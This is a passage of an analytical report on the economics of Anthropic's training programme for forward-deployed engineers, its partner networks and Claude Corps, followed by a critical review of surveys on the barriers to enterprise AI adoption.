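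The sums can be small. The insurer handles 600 water-damage claims a week, or 31,200 a year. If the agent uses 50 cents' worth of Claude on each, the insurer pays Anthropic $15,600 a year. If Anthropic keeps half of that after computing costs, it recovers its $10,000 in about 15 months.

That estimate is generous because it assumes that every project succeeds and that none of the usage would have happened without the Academy. If half the projects fail, each success has to bring in $20,000. If the insurer would have put the same agent into production six months later anyway, Anthropic gains only six months of margin from the training, or $3,900. But the insurer is a small customer. An engineer at Morgan Stanley may build something that handles far more work, and a consultant at Deloitte can take Claude to one client after another. This may be why five of the eight employers that Anthropic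 named at the launch are consultancies.

Anthropic describes its motives more broadly. Corfield told Millward that the skills gap is "a market problem" and that the company has a duty of care to make sure the technology "lands properly". IT之家's *Anthropic斥资1亿美元培养前沿部署工程师，聚焦五大人才特质* (2026), a Chinese report on a Business Insider interview with Corfield and Shambhavi, adds that, as Anthropic prepares to go public, the programme makes more companies familiar with its products and increases the use of Claude. This commercial motive and the duty of care mostly favour the same decisions, because a deployment that goes badly hurts the customer and soon stops using Claude. They would conflict if the best advice for a customer were to use a cheaper model, or no model.

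### Which of the skills work with other models?

Most of the residency's content would help an engineer who never used Claude again.

| Skill | Use with a rival's model |
|---|---|
| Choosing a problem worth solving | fully transferable |
| Getting access to company data and joining it correctly | fully transferable |
| Passing a security review | mostly transferable, though answers about the supplier change |
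| Writing evals and agreeing on a threshold | fully transferable |
| Teaching colleagues and handing over | fully transferable |
| Building MCP servers | mostly transferable, since other developers support the standard |
| Writing instructions, skills and sub-agents | partly transferable, after new testing |
| Knowing Claude's typical mistakes, prices and settings | hardly transferable |

Anthropic's description of a good candidate supports this reading. Shambhavi and Corfield listed five qualities, according to IT之家, and none of them is specific to Claude.

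The general skills are worth more to the engineer because they raise her pay at any company that wants an agent in production. Knowing how Claude behaves raises her pay only at companies that use Claude, and part of that knowledge will go out of date when the next model is released. She pays little to learn either, unless the insurer holds back a raise.

The engineer's knowledge of Claude speeds up the insurer's first project. Her general skills would still be useful if the insurer changed suppliers, but they are also the most likely to get her hired away.

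Most of the obstacles between a pilot and a paid production system aren't specific to Claude, so Anthropic has to pay to teach people how to get past them, even though this also helps its competitors. If an insurer's security team blocks a project, the company won't use Claude any more than before, however well its engineer knows the model's settings.

Anthropic's share of the benefit depends on its share of the market. Anthropic (2025) put its share of the enterprise market at 40%, up from 24%, citing the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. If trained engineers chose suppliers in proportion to market share, Anthropic would receive 40 cents of every extra dollar that companies spent on AI models. A supplier with 5% of the market would receive five cents and would do better to teach only its own product. An engineer whose first project used Claude is also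 more likely than average to choose it for the second.

### Does the training lock customers in?

That last tendency leads to an objection. The insurer relies on its engineer for advice about which model to buy, and one of the sellers trained her. She knows Claude best, her working examples use it, and her badge is worth more if Claude stays popular. She can honestly recommend Claude because she would finish sooner with it.

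Becker similarly argued that people whose training is specific to an industry or a country are less likely to leave it, because they would lose part of their investment. For example, French lawyers rarely move to the United States even when American lawyers earn more. By the same reasoning, an engineer whose skills are specific to one vendor's product is less likely to leave that product, and her employer may stay with it because she does.

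Anthropic also rewards consultancies for keeping their people active on Claude. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (2026), a firm's standing depends partly on how many of its staff hold a current certificate and have used Claude in the past 90 days. The lowest full tier requires ten such people. A ten-person firm would fall below the requirement if one engineer spent four months on a client's project with OpenAI's models and never opened Claude. But she could avoid this by opening Claude once a quarter, and the firm would get 90 days' notice before losing its tier, so the rule is only a mild incentive.

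The main reply is that most of the skill transfers to other companies' models, and that knowing how to write evals makes it easier to switch, because the insurer can test a rival's model on its own insurance claims.

Many of the people who take the training also use several models. Accenture (2025) announced a partnership with OpenAI eight days before Anthropic announced its own large partnership with Accenture. Under the OpenAI deal, Accenture intended to have more staff trained through OpenAI Certifications than any other company. CRN's *OpenAI’s Inaugural Partner Network Is Officially Live; What Partners Need To Know* quotes Copie, an executive who called his firm "model-agnostic" and said it chooses a model for each use. He also described the firm as "all in on AWS". A customer can be free to change models and still depend heavily on the cloud company it buys them through.

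How strongly the insurer is tied to Claude depends on the cost of switching. Suppose a rival's model is 30% cheaper, which would save $4,680 a year, and an engineer needs three weeks to rewrite the instructions and rerun the tests. If the engineer costs $200,000 a year, the switch costs about $11,500 and takes two and a half years to pay off, so the insurer will probably stay with Claude. A company with 100 times the usage would save $468,000 a year, so even a switch that took ten times as much work would pay for itself in about three months.

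The training therefore makes small customers more likely than large ones to stay with Claude, but only when a competing model is no more than modestly cheaper or better. The risk of lock-in is greatest where one Claude-trained engineer makes the decision alone. An insurer can reduce that risk cheaply by asking the engineer to run the eval on two suppliers' models before the contract is due for renewal.

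### Consultancies as a sales channel

The residency is the most intensive part of a larger effort to reach customers through other firms. Anthropic launched the Claude Partner Network on 12 March 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic commits $100M to Claude Partner Network* (2026) described the network's purpose as making Claude the default AI platform for the world's largest companies. The network's $100 million pays for training, technical support and shared marketing. CRN reported that a significant portion would go directly to the partner firms.

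More than 40,000 firms had applied by early June. Anthropic sorts those that qualify into three tiers:

| Tier | Active certified people | Joint customers in production | Published customer stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Preferred | 100 | 15 | 3 |
| Global Premier | 1,000 | 100, across at least three regions | 15 |

A public directory shows customers each firm's tier, certified staff and past deployments. Having more certified staff helps a consultancy win work now, so it has a reason to put people through exams even though they may leave. But a certificate belongs to the person who earned it. If 20 certified consultants leave a firm that has 110, the firm drops below the Preferred requirement and has to train or hire at least ten more to meet it again. The tiers make turnover more costly for the consultancy, while Anthropic's total number of trained people stays the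 same.

On 14 June, about three months after Anthropic launched its network, OpenAI (2026) announced a partner network with $150 million of investment, three tiers and a target of 300,000 certified consultants by the end of the year. Starting from zero, it would have to certify 1,500 people a day for the remaining 200 days. Even if all the money went to training, it would come to $500 a person, one-twentieth of what Anthropic may spend on each resident. The real figure must be lower, because OpenAI's partnerships chief, Kapase, told CRN (*OpenAI's New Partner Network*) that the money would also support marketing and help cover the cost of delivering services. For $500, a firm can offer an online course and an exam, but hardly any time with an experienced engineer.

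OpenAI's network includes sales performance in its tiers. Anthropic's network credits new business separately, so a firm can rise by getting existing customers into production. The difference is slight, since customers in production also pay for Claude every day.

### Accenture as pupil, customer and competitor

Accenture has the most complicated relationship with Anthropic. Under the partnership Anthropic announced in December 2025, about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude, including Accenture's FDEs, which it calls "reinvention deployed engineers". The two companies also set up a business group dedicated to selling and installing Claude, and agreed to invest jointly in a centre for designing new products. Becker's theory would predict that they share the centre's cost, because much of what it produces is useful only to the two of them.

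Accenture is also a large customer. Anthropic said that tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use its coding agent, Claude Code, and called this its largest deployment so far. Other consultancies have since announced larger rollouts. According to Anthropic, Cognizant has rolled Claude out to roughly 350,000 staff, Deloitte is making it available to 470,000, and KPMG is introducing it across a workforce of more than 276,000. The total is nearly 1.1 million people, but these figures measure access, and a consultant who rarely uses Claude learns little and brings in little revenue.

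A consultancy that uses Claude internally gains experience that it can sell. If Deloitte's auditors find that an agent misreads a certain kind of invoice, its consultants can warn a client before the client runs into the same problem. Anthropic says the best partners try the newest models on their own work first.

Yet Anthropic also competes with these firms through Ode, which it partly owns. Suppose a bank will pay $2 million for a project and then $300,000 a year for Claude. Anthropic gets the $300,000 a year whether Accenture or Ode wins the project. If Ode wins and makes a 40% margin, Anthropic also gets a share of Ode's profit, which would be a one-time $160,000 if its share is about a fifth. Anthropic would therefore slightly prefer Ode to win, but it would much rather see Accenture do the work than have the bank wait a year for Ode or choose another model. So it makes sense for Anthropic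 to train Accenture's engineers, even though some of them will compete with Ode's.

The Academy also puts the consultancies in an awkward position, because their engineers train alongside engineers from Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Morgan Stanley, the kind of company that hires consultancies to do this work. Every bank that learns to run its own deployments needs less outside help. If Accenture stayed away, the banks would still learn, and its rivals would have a badge that it lacked. Ramalingam of Accenture told Millward that joining would deepen its engineers' expertise in Claude and help it deliver value to clients faster. Joining would also protect the firm's position with a supplier that now has several ways of reaching the same customers.

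### Is the Academy the first of its kind?

Anthropic's description of the Academy as "the first of its kind from an AI company" is wrong if it refers to training other companies' staff. Microsoft, Google and AWS have offered certificates in their products for years. Long before the current shortage of forward-deployed engineers, Google Cloud also ran an Advanced Solutions Lab, where customers' engineers spent several weeks studying machine learning beside Google's specialists.

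OpenAI came closest to matching the residency. In February 2026, it formed alliances with several consultancies. Fortune (2026) reported that the firms were building teams certified on OpenAI's technology and that OpenAI's own FDEs would work alongside them. In June, more than three months before the Academy opened, OpenAI began to pilot a programme called Forward Deployed Experts. Kapase told CRN that it was the company's highest level of training for partners, held at its headquarters and led by its own engineers, and that she wanted participants to operate "as an extension of our team".

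OpenAI offered its pilot only to top-tier partners, while Anthropic also takes engineers from customers such as Novo Nordisk. OpenAI's announcement mentions exposure to technologies and playbooks but no required project or final assessment. Anthropic can fairly make the narrower claim that it was the first big AI developer to combine in-person teaching, 12 weeks on a named project and an exam, and to open the combination to customers. The project is also the part that would be hardest for a rival to copy quickly.

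In 1993 the network equipment maker Cisco introduced an expert certificate with a hands-on laboratory exam, and for years it required its top resellers to employ people who had passed. Anthropic's tiers work in much the same way. Cisco engineers learn Cisco's own commands, but they also learn how networks route traffic, which applies to any manufacturer's equipment. Many of them have gone on to work with competitors' equipment, but the certificates also gave Cisco a large supply of people who found its products the easiest to install.

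It is hard to tell from salary surveys how much such a certificate is worth to the person who earns it. Certified engineers may earn more than others because they learned something from the exam, because passing it proved what they already knew, or because ambitious people are more likely to take exams. Suppose certified engineers earn $12,000 more on average, but were already earning $8,000 more before they started the certification. The certificate then accounts for at most $4,000 of the difference. Salary figures for the Academy's badge holders will be even harder to interpret, because employers pick the nominees.

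### Claude Corps

Claude Corps, Anthropic's program for nonprofits, spends far more per person than the Academy and is far less likely to earn the money back. It will place 1,000 fellows with at least 400 American nonprofits for 12 months each. The initial commitment is $150 million, or $150,000 per fellow, which is 15 times the Academy's budget per engineer. More than half of that goes to an $85,000 salary, and the rest has to cover benefits, training, relocation, evaluation and a generous allowance of Claude usage.

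The Academy wants senior engineers nominated by their employers, while Claude Corps takes applicants with less than two years of full-time work, whatever their education. Corps fellows get intensive training at the start and then five hours a week, or roughly 250 hours over the year, compared with four days of classes for an Academy resident. The extra training makes sense because a fellow at a food bank in Texas may be the only person there who knows how to build anything with AI, and doesn't have years of engineering experience to draw on.

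Claude Corps departs further from Becker's theory. Fellows gain general skills without taking a pay cut, the nonprofits can't count on keeping them, and Anthropic pays for both the wages and the training. Extra spending on Claude can't plausibly cover this cost. At the same margin of one half, a fellow would have to bring in $300,000 of it to cover $150,000, and a charity that protects coral reefs is unlikely to spend anything like that. Anthropic says that companies building AI have a responsibility to invest in the workers AI disrupts, and it announced the programme together with its policy proposals on AI and jobs. It may also gain goodwill, some influence over the policy debate and 1,000 young people who know Claude well.

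*Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) quotes a critic's warning that "the fox can't guard the henhouse". The concern is fair, because Anthropic supplies the money, the strategy and the product, and a fellow trained only on Claude is poorly placed to tell a charity that it needs something else. But Anthropic has put a separate nonprofit, Social Finance, in charge of measuring whether the hosts and the fellows benefit. Anthropic has announced nothing similar for the Academy, where it has much more revenue at stake.

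## How do hiring, embedding and training compare?

The home insurer can get its water-damage agent into production by hiring an experienced FDE, paying a supplier to embed engineers, or sending its own engineer to the Academy.

| | Hiring an experienced FDE | Embedding a supplier's engineers | Training one's own engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per engineer | about $188,000 a year in salary | about $500,000 for six months | $10,000 from Anthropic, plus about $33,500 in salary over 12 weeks |
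| Time until useful | about three months to recruit, then weeks to learn the company | weeks, once there is a contract | one week of teaching, then 12 weeks on a first project |
| Customers reached | one | dozens to a few hundred per supplier | possibly thousands |
| Who keeps the knowledge | the employer, until she leaves | mostly the supplier | the employer, until she leaves |
| Dependence on the supplier | low | high | moderate |
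| Effect on the total supply of FDEs | small, because she usually leaves a similar job | modest, when the supplier trains newcomers | largest |

The embedding cost assumes a price of $1.5 million for a team of three, somewhat less than the few million dollars LogicGate paid Ode for one project.

### What the money buys

Employers keep paying the engineers' salaries, in addition to the $10,000 Anthropic spends on each engineer. At the median salary of roughly $145,000 that Fore reported for ordinary software engineers, 12 weeks cost about $33,500. Residents are senior, so the actual cost is probably higher, and at $200,000 a year it would be $46,000. Even at the lower salary, 10,000 residents cost their employers $335 million, more than three times what Anthropic spends.

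Most of that $335 million pays for work rather than training, because the residents spend the 12 weeks building systems their employers wanted. An FDE on the median advertised salary would earn about $43,400 in the same 12 weeks. A resident costs $43,500, including Anthropic's $10,000, so the first project costs almost the same either way. From the second project on, the trained engineer is cheaper as long as her salary stays below an FDE's.

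Anthropic could instead have used the $100 million to pay the salaries of about 530 FDEs for a year, or about 400 if benefits and payroll taxes add a third. Each salary is about 19 times the $10,000 spent per trainee, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the salaries buy a year of work from people who mostly have the skill already, while the $10,000 buys only instruction.

Claude Corps looks expensive because its $150,000 per fellow includes wages. CodePath employs the fellows with the programme's money, according to Anthropic's *Program overview*. The NonProfit Times' *Anthropic Launches ‘Claude Corps’ With $150M Pledge* adds that host organisations receive a $10,000 grant. When wages are counted for both programmes, a fellow costs about $2,900 a week and an Academy resident about $3,600. Claude Corps, which looked 15 times as expensive, costs less per week mainly because its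 fellows earn less.

Microsoft has budgeted $417,000 a person, and Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* puts the total that four suppliers committed between May and July at roughly $9 billion. These supplier budgets are planned spending before customers pay anything back, so the insurer can't use them to work out what an embedded engineer would cost it.

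### How soon is each engineer useful?

Nobody seems to have measured and published how long a new FDE takes to become productive. HackerNoon's *Engineer Onboarding*, an informal account of software teams in general, explains why managers' estimates are unreliable. Most managers first give the days or weeks until a new engineer delivers something, then admit that onboarding isn't over by then. A new FDE at the insurer could finish a connector in her second week and still not know which claims need a surveyor.

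Suppliers publish how long their projects take. At the software company Salesforce, some FDEs work in pods of two engineers and a strategist. Each pod spends about three months with one client to launch an agent for one or two uses. Forrester reports that AWS aims for 45 minutes to an idea, 45 hours to a prototype and 45 days for a customer engagement. Salesforce makes the most striking claim in the title of its *Accelerating Agentforce Deployments from 6 Months to 3 Weeks Across 150 Enterprises*.

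A cut that large would let a team reach many more customers. To serve 150 customers in a year at six months each, Salesforce would need 75 three-person pods, or 225 people. At three weeks each, it would need nine pods, or 27 people. But Salesforce installs its own agent product, often for companies that already keep their customer records in its software. Connecting the insurer's 1990s policy system would take longer.

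If the insurer starts recruiting an FDE in January, she will probably arrive in April and need some weeks to learn how the company works. An engineer who gets a place in the residency at once could finish her first project in April. Embedded engineers would probably be quickest if the insurer already had a contract with their employer, but a new supplier has to pass procurement and the security questionnaire first. Training can therefore be at least as fast as hiring if the company can get a place and the engineer succeeds on her first attempt.

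### Can a resident replace an experienced FDE?

The best argument for the resident is that she already knows the company when the course begins. Corfield told Millward that people inside a company "know the systems", the data and the constraints. According to Forrester, decades of business rules at most large companies exist only in spreadsheets, in how staff handle exceptions and in the heads of people who have been there for 15 years or more. An agent can't read these rules until somebody writes them down.

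An outsider has to collect this knowledge on site. In First Round Review's *So You Want to Hire a Forward Deployed Engineer*, Shilpa Balaji, a former Palantir FDE who later led its FDE recruiting, describes spending weeks in a small German town with two colleagues, visiting a customer's factory floor. She says that what engineers find there is very different from what the contract describes. The insurer's own engineer would start with some of this knowledge, though less than her years of service suggest, because she may have maintained the claims database for a decade without watching a handler settle a claim.

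Uber tried something in between. It sent 30 of its most AI-proficient engineers to work inside departments such as finance, legal and human resources. Its technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said that process diagrams and documentation were not enough to automate the work. According to The State of AI, each small team tested its agent with other people who did the same job and shipped it on the tenth day. Uber ran 16 teams in two months. Analysing how to allocate capital across 150 cities used to take 15 hours and now takes 30 minutes, and a financial report that took two days now takes ten minutes.

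Naga was most surprised by how quickly engineers who were new to a department noticed problems that its own staff had stopped seeing. If he is right, a good person for the job knows the company but not the department, so the insurer might do better to give its claims project to an engineer from another part of the business. However, the figures come from Uber itself and measure speed, not whether the faster reports are as accurate. Uber also has far more strong engineers to choose from than a home insurer does.

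The evidence on how much experience an FDE needs is mixed. At Palantir, recent graduates made up much of the FDE workforce, and Balaji avoided candidates who had spent more than ten years at a big technology company because she found them often set in their ways. Ode prefers engineers with at least ten years' experience, and the Academy wants senior people. Palantir's record suggests that a capable engineer can learn the job without long experience. But its graduates passed the same interviews as its software engineers, and Balaji had two colleagues with her in Germany, whereas an Academy resident leads her project while Anthropic's engineers advise a whole group from outside.

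An experienced FDE has also seen a wider variety of companies. One who changes clients every three months will have worked at eight after two years, so when a project stalls, she has some idea of what worked last time.

A supplier's FDE also has access to the people who build the product. Orosz defines the job as alternating between customers' teams and the supplier's core product team. At Serval, a start-up that makes AI software for IT departments, FDEs have built more than 60 connections to other companies' software, according to First Round Review. If Claude consistently misreads one kind of plumber's invoice, an Anthropic engineer can take the problem to colleagues who work on the model, while the resident can only report it and build a workaround.

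A resident can therefore probably replace an experienced FDE on a moderately difficult project at her own company, and is more likely to manage it on her second and third projects. She is a poor substitute when a capable team has already failed, as BBVA's had with its credit tool. The consultants in the residency will start at their next client with one project's experience, like the insurer's engineer, but without inside knowledge of the company. They do have practice at starting work in unfamiliar companies, which she lacks.

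### A large bank

A bank with thousands of software engineers might have 40 processes that could suit an agent. Embedding a team for each process would cost $60 million at $1.5 million per team, and few suppliers could provide that many people. The bank would do better to pay for one embedded team on the hardest project and have several of its own engineers work with that team.

The bank could meanwhile nominate 20 engineers for the residency, at a cost of about $670,000 in salaries. If half of their first projects succeed, the bank will have ten more systems in production. Recruiters will notice the badges, but if five of the 20 leave within a year, the remaining 15 could still attempt most of the rest of the list in the following year, at two projects each. The bank can also afford to hire one proven FDE to review their work, who could stop several of them from making the same mistake.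 At $620,000, the total pay that Christian & Timbers reported for the most sought-after people, she would cost $31,000 per resident.

The main danger for the bank is that the embedded team never leaves and the supplier becomes harder to replace. Forrester expects companies to end up with permanent teams of forward-deployed engineers on their own payroll. It advises them to count, two years from now, how many engineers in the building work for the supplier and how many work for them.

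### A mid-sized manufacturer

A pump maker with 800 employees and five software engineers wants an agent that drafts price quotations from customers' drawings. It expects to save 3,000 hours of work a year, worth $120,000 at $40 an hour. An embedded team at $1.5 million would take more than 12 years to pay for itself. A full-time FDE would earn more each year than the agent saved, so hiring one would pay for itself only if she found other projects as valuable.

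Big suppliers would probably turn this customer down anyway. Convective's *The Forward-Deployed Engineer Gap* notes that AWS launched its programme with customers such as the NFL, the NBA and Southwest Airlines, and argues that embedding is profitable only on large accounts. Convective benefits from this argument because it sells AI engineering to mid-sized companies, but start-ups also favour bigger customers. Serval now prioritises those with more than 1,000 employees, and Ironclad, which makes contract-management software, eventually reserved its equivalent of FDEs for the customers who paid the most.

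The residency is by far the best value on paper, because the company would recover the $33,500 in salary in under four months, but the pump maker may have nobody who meets the entry requirements. If it does, it would give up a fifth of its software team for three months, and nobody else could maintain the agent if the engineer it sent later left.

A small specialist firm is the safer choice for the first project. Two engineers for six weeks at $8,000 a week each would cost $96,000, which the savings would cover in about ten months. The pump maker should put one of its own engineers on the project from the first day, and hold back the final payment until that engineer has changed the agent and rerun the eval without help. She might then be ready to apply for the residency with a second project.

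### An AI start-up

A start-up that sells an AI product needs FDEs to install it at other companies. If an FDE on $188,000 handles four customers a year, each installation costs $47,000 in salary. When the data-analysis company Looker was growing in the 2010s, its chief executive wanted customers to pay about $25,000 a year. At that price, a customer's fees would take nearly two years to cover the installation, compared with under three months for a customer paying $200,000 a year.

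Nazarova advises AI companies to rent engineers for their first deployments and to hire once they understand the job. Her firm rents out such engineers, but she acknowledges that an outside firm can take the know-how with it when it leaves, which is a large loss for a young company. Jake Stauch, who runs Serval, values FDEs because the person who hears a customer's complaint can also fix the product. A hired firm might fix the problem for that customer only, and the start-up would learn little.

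The founders should therefore do the first few deployments themselves and pay for outside help with self-contained tasks, such as moving the product to Amazon's cloud. When they hire, they may not need an FDE. Tiffany Siu, head of talent at the venture capital firm First Round, describes a founder who wanted one until the two of them went through the daily work. The start-up needed someone to set up the existing product reliably, which takes much less programming.

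The Academy is a poor fit for this start-up, because losing a senior engineer for a quarter is harder on a team of ten than on a larger one, and the start-up's difficulties are mostly inside its customers' systems. It would gain more if its customers sent engineers to the Academy. A hospital with a trained engineer can arrange data access and run the tests itself, so the start-up's FDE can handle more than four customers a year.

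### Where the routes feed each other, and where they compete

Training provides engineers for embedding, because many residents work for consultancies that will send them to clients. Forrester thinks only the largest integrators can staff thousands of these jobs, and reports that Cognizant set up a unit for Europe, the Middle East and Africa that aims for 5,000 certified engineers. Embedding can also train the customer's engineers, if they share the work instead of just receiving the result. Hiring spreads the skills people learned in either way to other companies.

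Embedding and training compete first for the same engineers. Coaching every resident for an hour a week would take about 80 Anthropic engineers, who could instead form about 27 embedded teams of three and might finish 54 six-month projects in a year. As coaches, they could support thousands of residents' projects, so coaching is the better use of their time even if most of the residents would have succeeded without it. But a customer with an urgent project will pay for an embedded team now, which makes it tempting to move engineers out of coaching.

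Firms that embed engineers also compete for the academy's graduates. In November, The Information reported that AI developers and private equity firms were still working out how to hire enough engineers for their joint ventures. If Ode recruited 2% of 10,000 badge holders, it would add 200 people to a team of about 160. That might leave 200 employers without the one person who understood their agent, and some could then pay Ode to send an engineer to maintain it.

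Other courses may relieve some of this pressure. In November O'Reilly (2026), a publisher of technical books and courses, advertised an intensive course in forward deployed engineering, claiming that the job had previously had no training path, although the Academy had opened seven weeks earlier. The course could help engineers whose employers won't nominate them for the Academy, if they can find a company that will let them practise on a live system.

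## Is a lack of skilled people what holds back AI in companies?

The Census Bureau's latest figures show that 25.0% of American businesses use AI and 28.2% expect to be using it within six months (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 37% of respondents to a May and June 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey attributed any operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier. If a shortage of skilled people explains these figures, the Academy is aimed at the right problem.

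The two figures measure different things. The Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks, so a plumber who used ChatGPT to word a quotation counts as much as a bank with 40 agents in production. Until November 2025 the question covered only "producing goods or services", and the share under that wording had reached about 10%. The broader question gave about 18%, according to TechInformed, so a chart that joins the two series would show a false jump. The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when an executive order led the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. Willison, who found the change, hopes the note will prevent confusion (*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026).

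Most businesses are small, so the national figure mainly describes small businesses. In early October, 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to a longer Census questionnaire from the previous winter. At that time, 18% of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32% of workers. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions.

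McKinsey's 1,719 respondents work for much larger organisations. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that 36% of them are at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI somewhere. The question about AI's contribution to profit counts any positive amount, and a respondent in marketing may only be guessing at the answer. Only 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and also called its value significant. That share was also flat. Samples of this size would show a large rise but could miss one of two or three percentage points.

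Over the same year, the share of large organisations that were scaling AI agents rose from 27% to 40%, but the share of companies that could see an effect of AI on their profits did not rise. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

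None of these surveys counts agents in production. Someone at the home insurer could truthfully report that the company uses AI even though the water-damage agent is still unfinished on a laptop.

### Six explanations for a stalled project

People who try to explain the gap mostly choose among six causes. The insurer could run into any of them.

| Explanation | How it would stop the claims agent | Would another FDE help? |
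|---|---|---|
| Too few skilled people | Nobody on the staff can build the connector or the eval | Yes |
| Poor data and old systems | The policy system has no interface, and customer numbers don't match | Yes, though a new policy system might help more |
| Security and legal review | The security team won't let medical notes leave the company | A little, by answering its questions sooner |
| Unclear returns | The agent saves five minutes a claim, and the saving never appears in the accounts | Only by finding a better task |
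| Resistance and unchanged work | Handlers redo every claim from the beginning | A little, because only managers can redesign the job |
| Unreliable models | The agent keeps paying for damage that the policy excludes | Partly, through tests and guardrails |

These explanations overlap, which makes surveys of barriers hard to interpret. If the connector to the old policy system is still unfinished after three months, the claims director might blame a lack of skilled staff, the IT manager might blame the old system, and an outside consultant might say that the company resists change.

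### The answer depends on who is asked

The Census Bureau has by far the largest survey of barriers to AI use, and a shortage of skills comes last among the main answers published for North Carolina, where AI use is within about a percentage point of the national average. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI* (Smith, 2026) reports that, of the businesses that did not plan to use AI in the next six months, 63% said it was not applicable to them. Lack of knowledge and worries about privacy or security were each cited by 22%, while 13% thought the technology wasn't mature enough, 7% found it too expensive, and 6% lacked skilled staff.

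Businesses could choose several answers. Even if none of those that ticked "not applicable" also cited a lack of skilled staff, the businesses that did cite it make up only 6 of the remaining 37 percentage points, or about one in six of those that might have a use for AI. The 22% that lacked knowledge have a skills problem of a sort, but the North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* explains that what they lack is knowledge of what AI can do. A short free course would help them with that more than hiring an engineer at $188,000 a year.

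This is good evidence about why most businesses don't use AI but poor evidence about why pilots stall, because the bureau asked only businesses with no plans to use it. A restaurant that has never tried to build an agent can't know that it would have needed an FDE, and a bank with ten stalled pilots wasn't asked. The response rate was also only around 10%, and businesses that care about AI may have been more willing to answer.

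The bureau asked businesses that use AI what they had changed in order to use it. In North Carolina, 63% had changed nothing, 16% had trained existing staff, 16% had developed new workflows and 1% had hired someone. The businesses that changed nothing probably bought a chatbot subscription and never needed to hire, so the 1% doesn't necessarily mean that skilled people are impossible to find.

A lack of skilled staff is not among the five obstacles to AI projects listed in *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025). In the first half of 2025, Project NANDA, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked executive sponsors and frontline users at 52 organisations to rate how often they met various obstacles, on a scale from one to ten. Unwillingness to adopt new tools came first, followed by concerns about the quality of the model's output, poor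 user experience, lack of executive sponsorship and difficult change management. It is unclear whether respondents rated a lack of skilled staff low or were never asked about it.

One in five respondents to McKinsey's survey said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, nearly three times the share of North Carolina's non-users who thought AI too expensive. The difference makes sense, because a company only gets a large bill for AI after it starts using a lot of it. Tara Balakrishnan, one of the McKinsey authors, concluded that the limiting factor is increasingly an organisation's "ability to absorb change". This is her interpretation, not the result of a question that ranked barriers.

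| Survey | Who answered | Main obstacle, in the sponsor's account | What the sponsor sells or promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, North Carolina results | Businesses with no plans to use AI | AI isn't applicable | Nothing |
| Challapally and colleagues | Sponsors and users of AI projects | Tools that don't learn | A framework for AI agents |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Staff at all levels, many in large companies | Limited ability to absorb change | Advice on changing organisations |
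| Christian & Timbers | Executives and FDEs | Too few elite engineers | Searches for such engineers |

Each private sponsor found the problem that it sells a solution to. They may all be right about their own customers, since a company that calls a search firm usually does need to hire someone. But each finding also supports its sponsor's sales pitch, which is a reason to give little weight to any single ranking.

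Sampling has a similar effect even without a commercial motive. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 business and IT leaders directly involved in their companies' AI initiatives. Hardly anyone in such a group would answer that AI is not applicable to their business. Their answers can help a company that has already started using AI, but they can't explain why three-quarters of American businesses haven't.

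### The claim that 95% fail

Challapally and colleagues are better known for writing that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. The claim spread as "95% of AI pilots fail", and share prices fell. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) argued that the market had taken the report as an indictment of AI as a whole, which was not quite the report's conclusion.

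The report draws on a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviews with people from 52 organisations, and a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. The 95% figure is for tools built for a particular task, such as the insurer's claims agent. Sixty per cent of organisations had investigated such tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had implemented one successfully.

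If 20% of organisations ran a pilot and 5% succeeded, one in four of those that ran a pilot succeeded. Those figures don't show that 95% of pilots failed, because the other 80% of organisations never ran one. General-purpose chatbots did much better even by the report's own count, since half of organisations had piloted one and 40% had implemented one.

A tool counted as successful only if users or executives had remarked that it caused a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. This definition requires a large and lasting effect, but accepts someone's remark as sufficient evidence of it. A system that saves the insurer £50,000 a year would count as a failure if the interviewee didn't mention it. The fact that nobody described a marked effect therefore doesn't justify the conclusion of "zero return".

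The sample is also small, and 5% of 52 organisations is only two or three. If it was three, the share among similar organisations could plausibly be from 1% to 16%. The report describes its figures as only "directionally accurate" and notes that sample sizes vary between categories.

Timing probably made the result worse. The research ended in June 2025, and according to the report, large enterprises took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full implementation. A pilot that such a company started in October 2024 could be going well and still count among the 95%.

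The more relevant result for skills is that systems developed with an outside supplier reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for systems that companies built themselves. Both rates are higher than the overall success rate of one in four, so either reaching deployment is an easier test than having a marked effect, or the two findings come from different groups of projects.

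Challapally and colleagues warn that companies that buy AI may differ from companies that build it, so buying may not be what causes the difference in results. Another likely reason for the difference is that companies tend to buy when someone already sells a product that solves their problem, and to build when their problem is unusual. If outside suppliers mostly transcribe calls while in-house teams work on a 1990s policy system, the suppliers will appear twice as successful even if the engineers are equally able.

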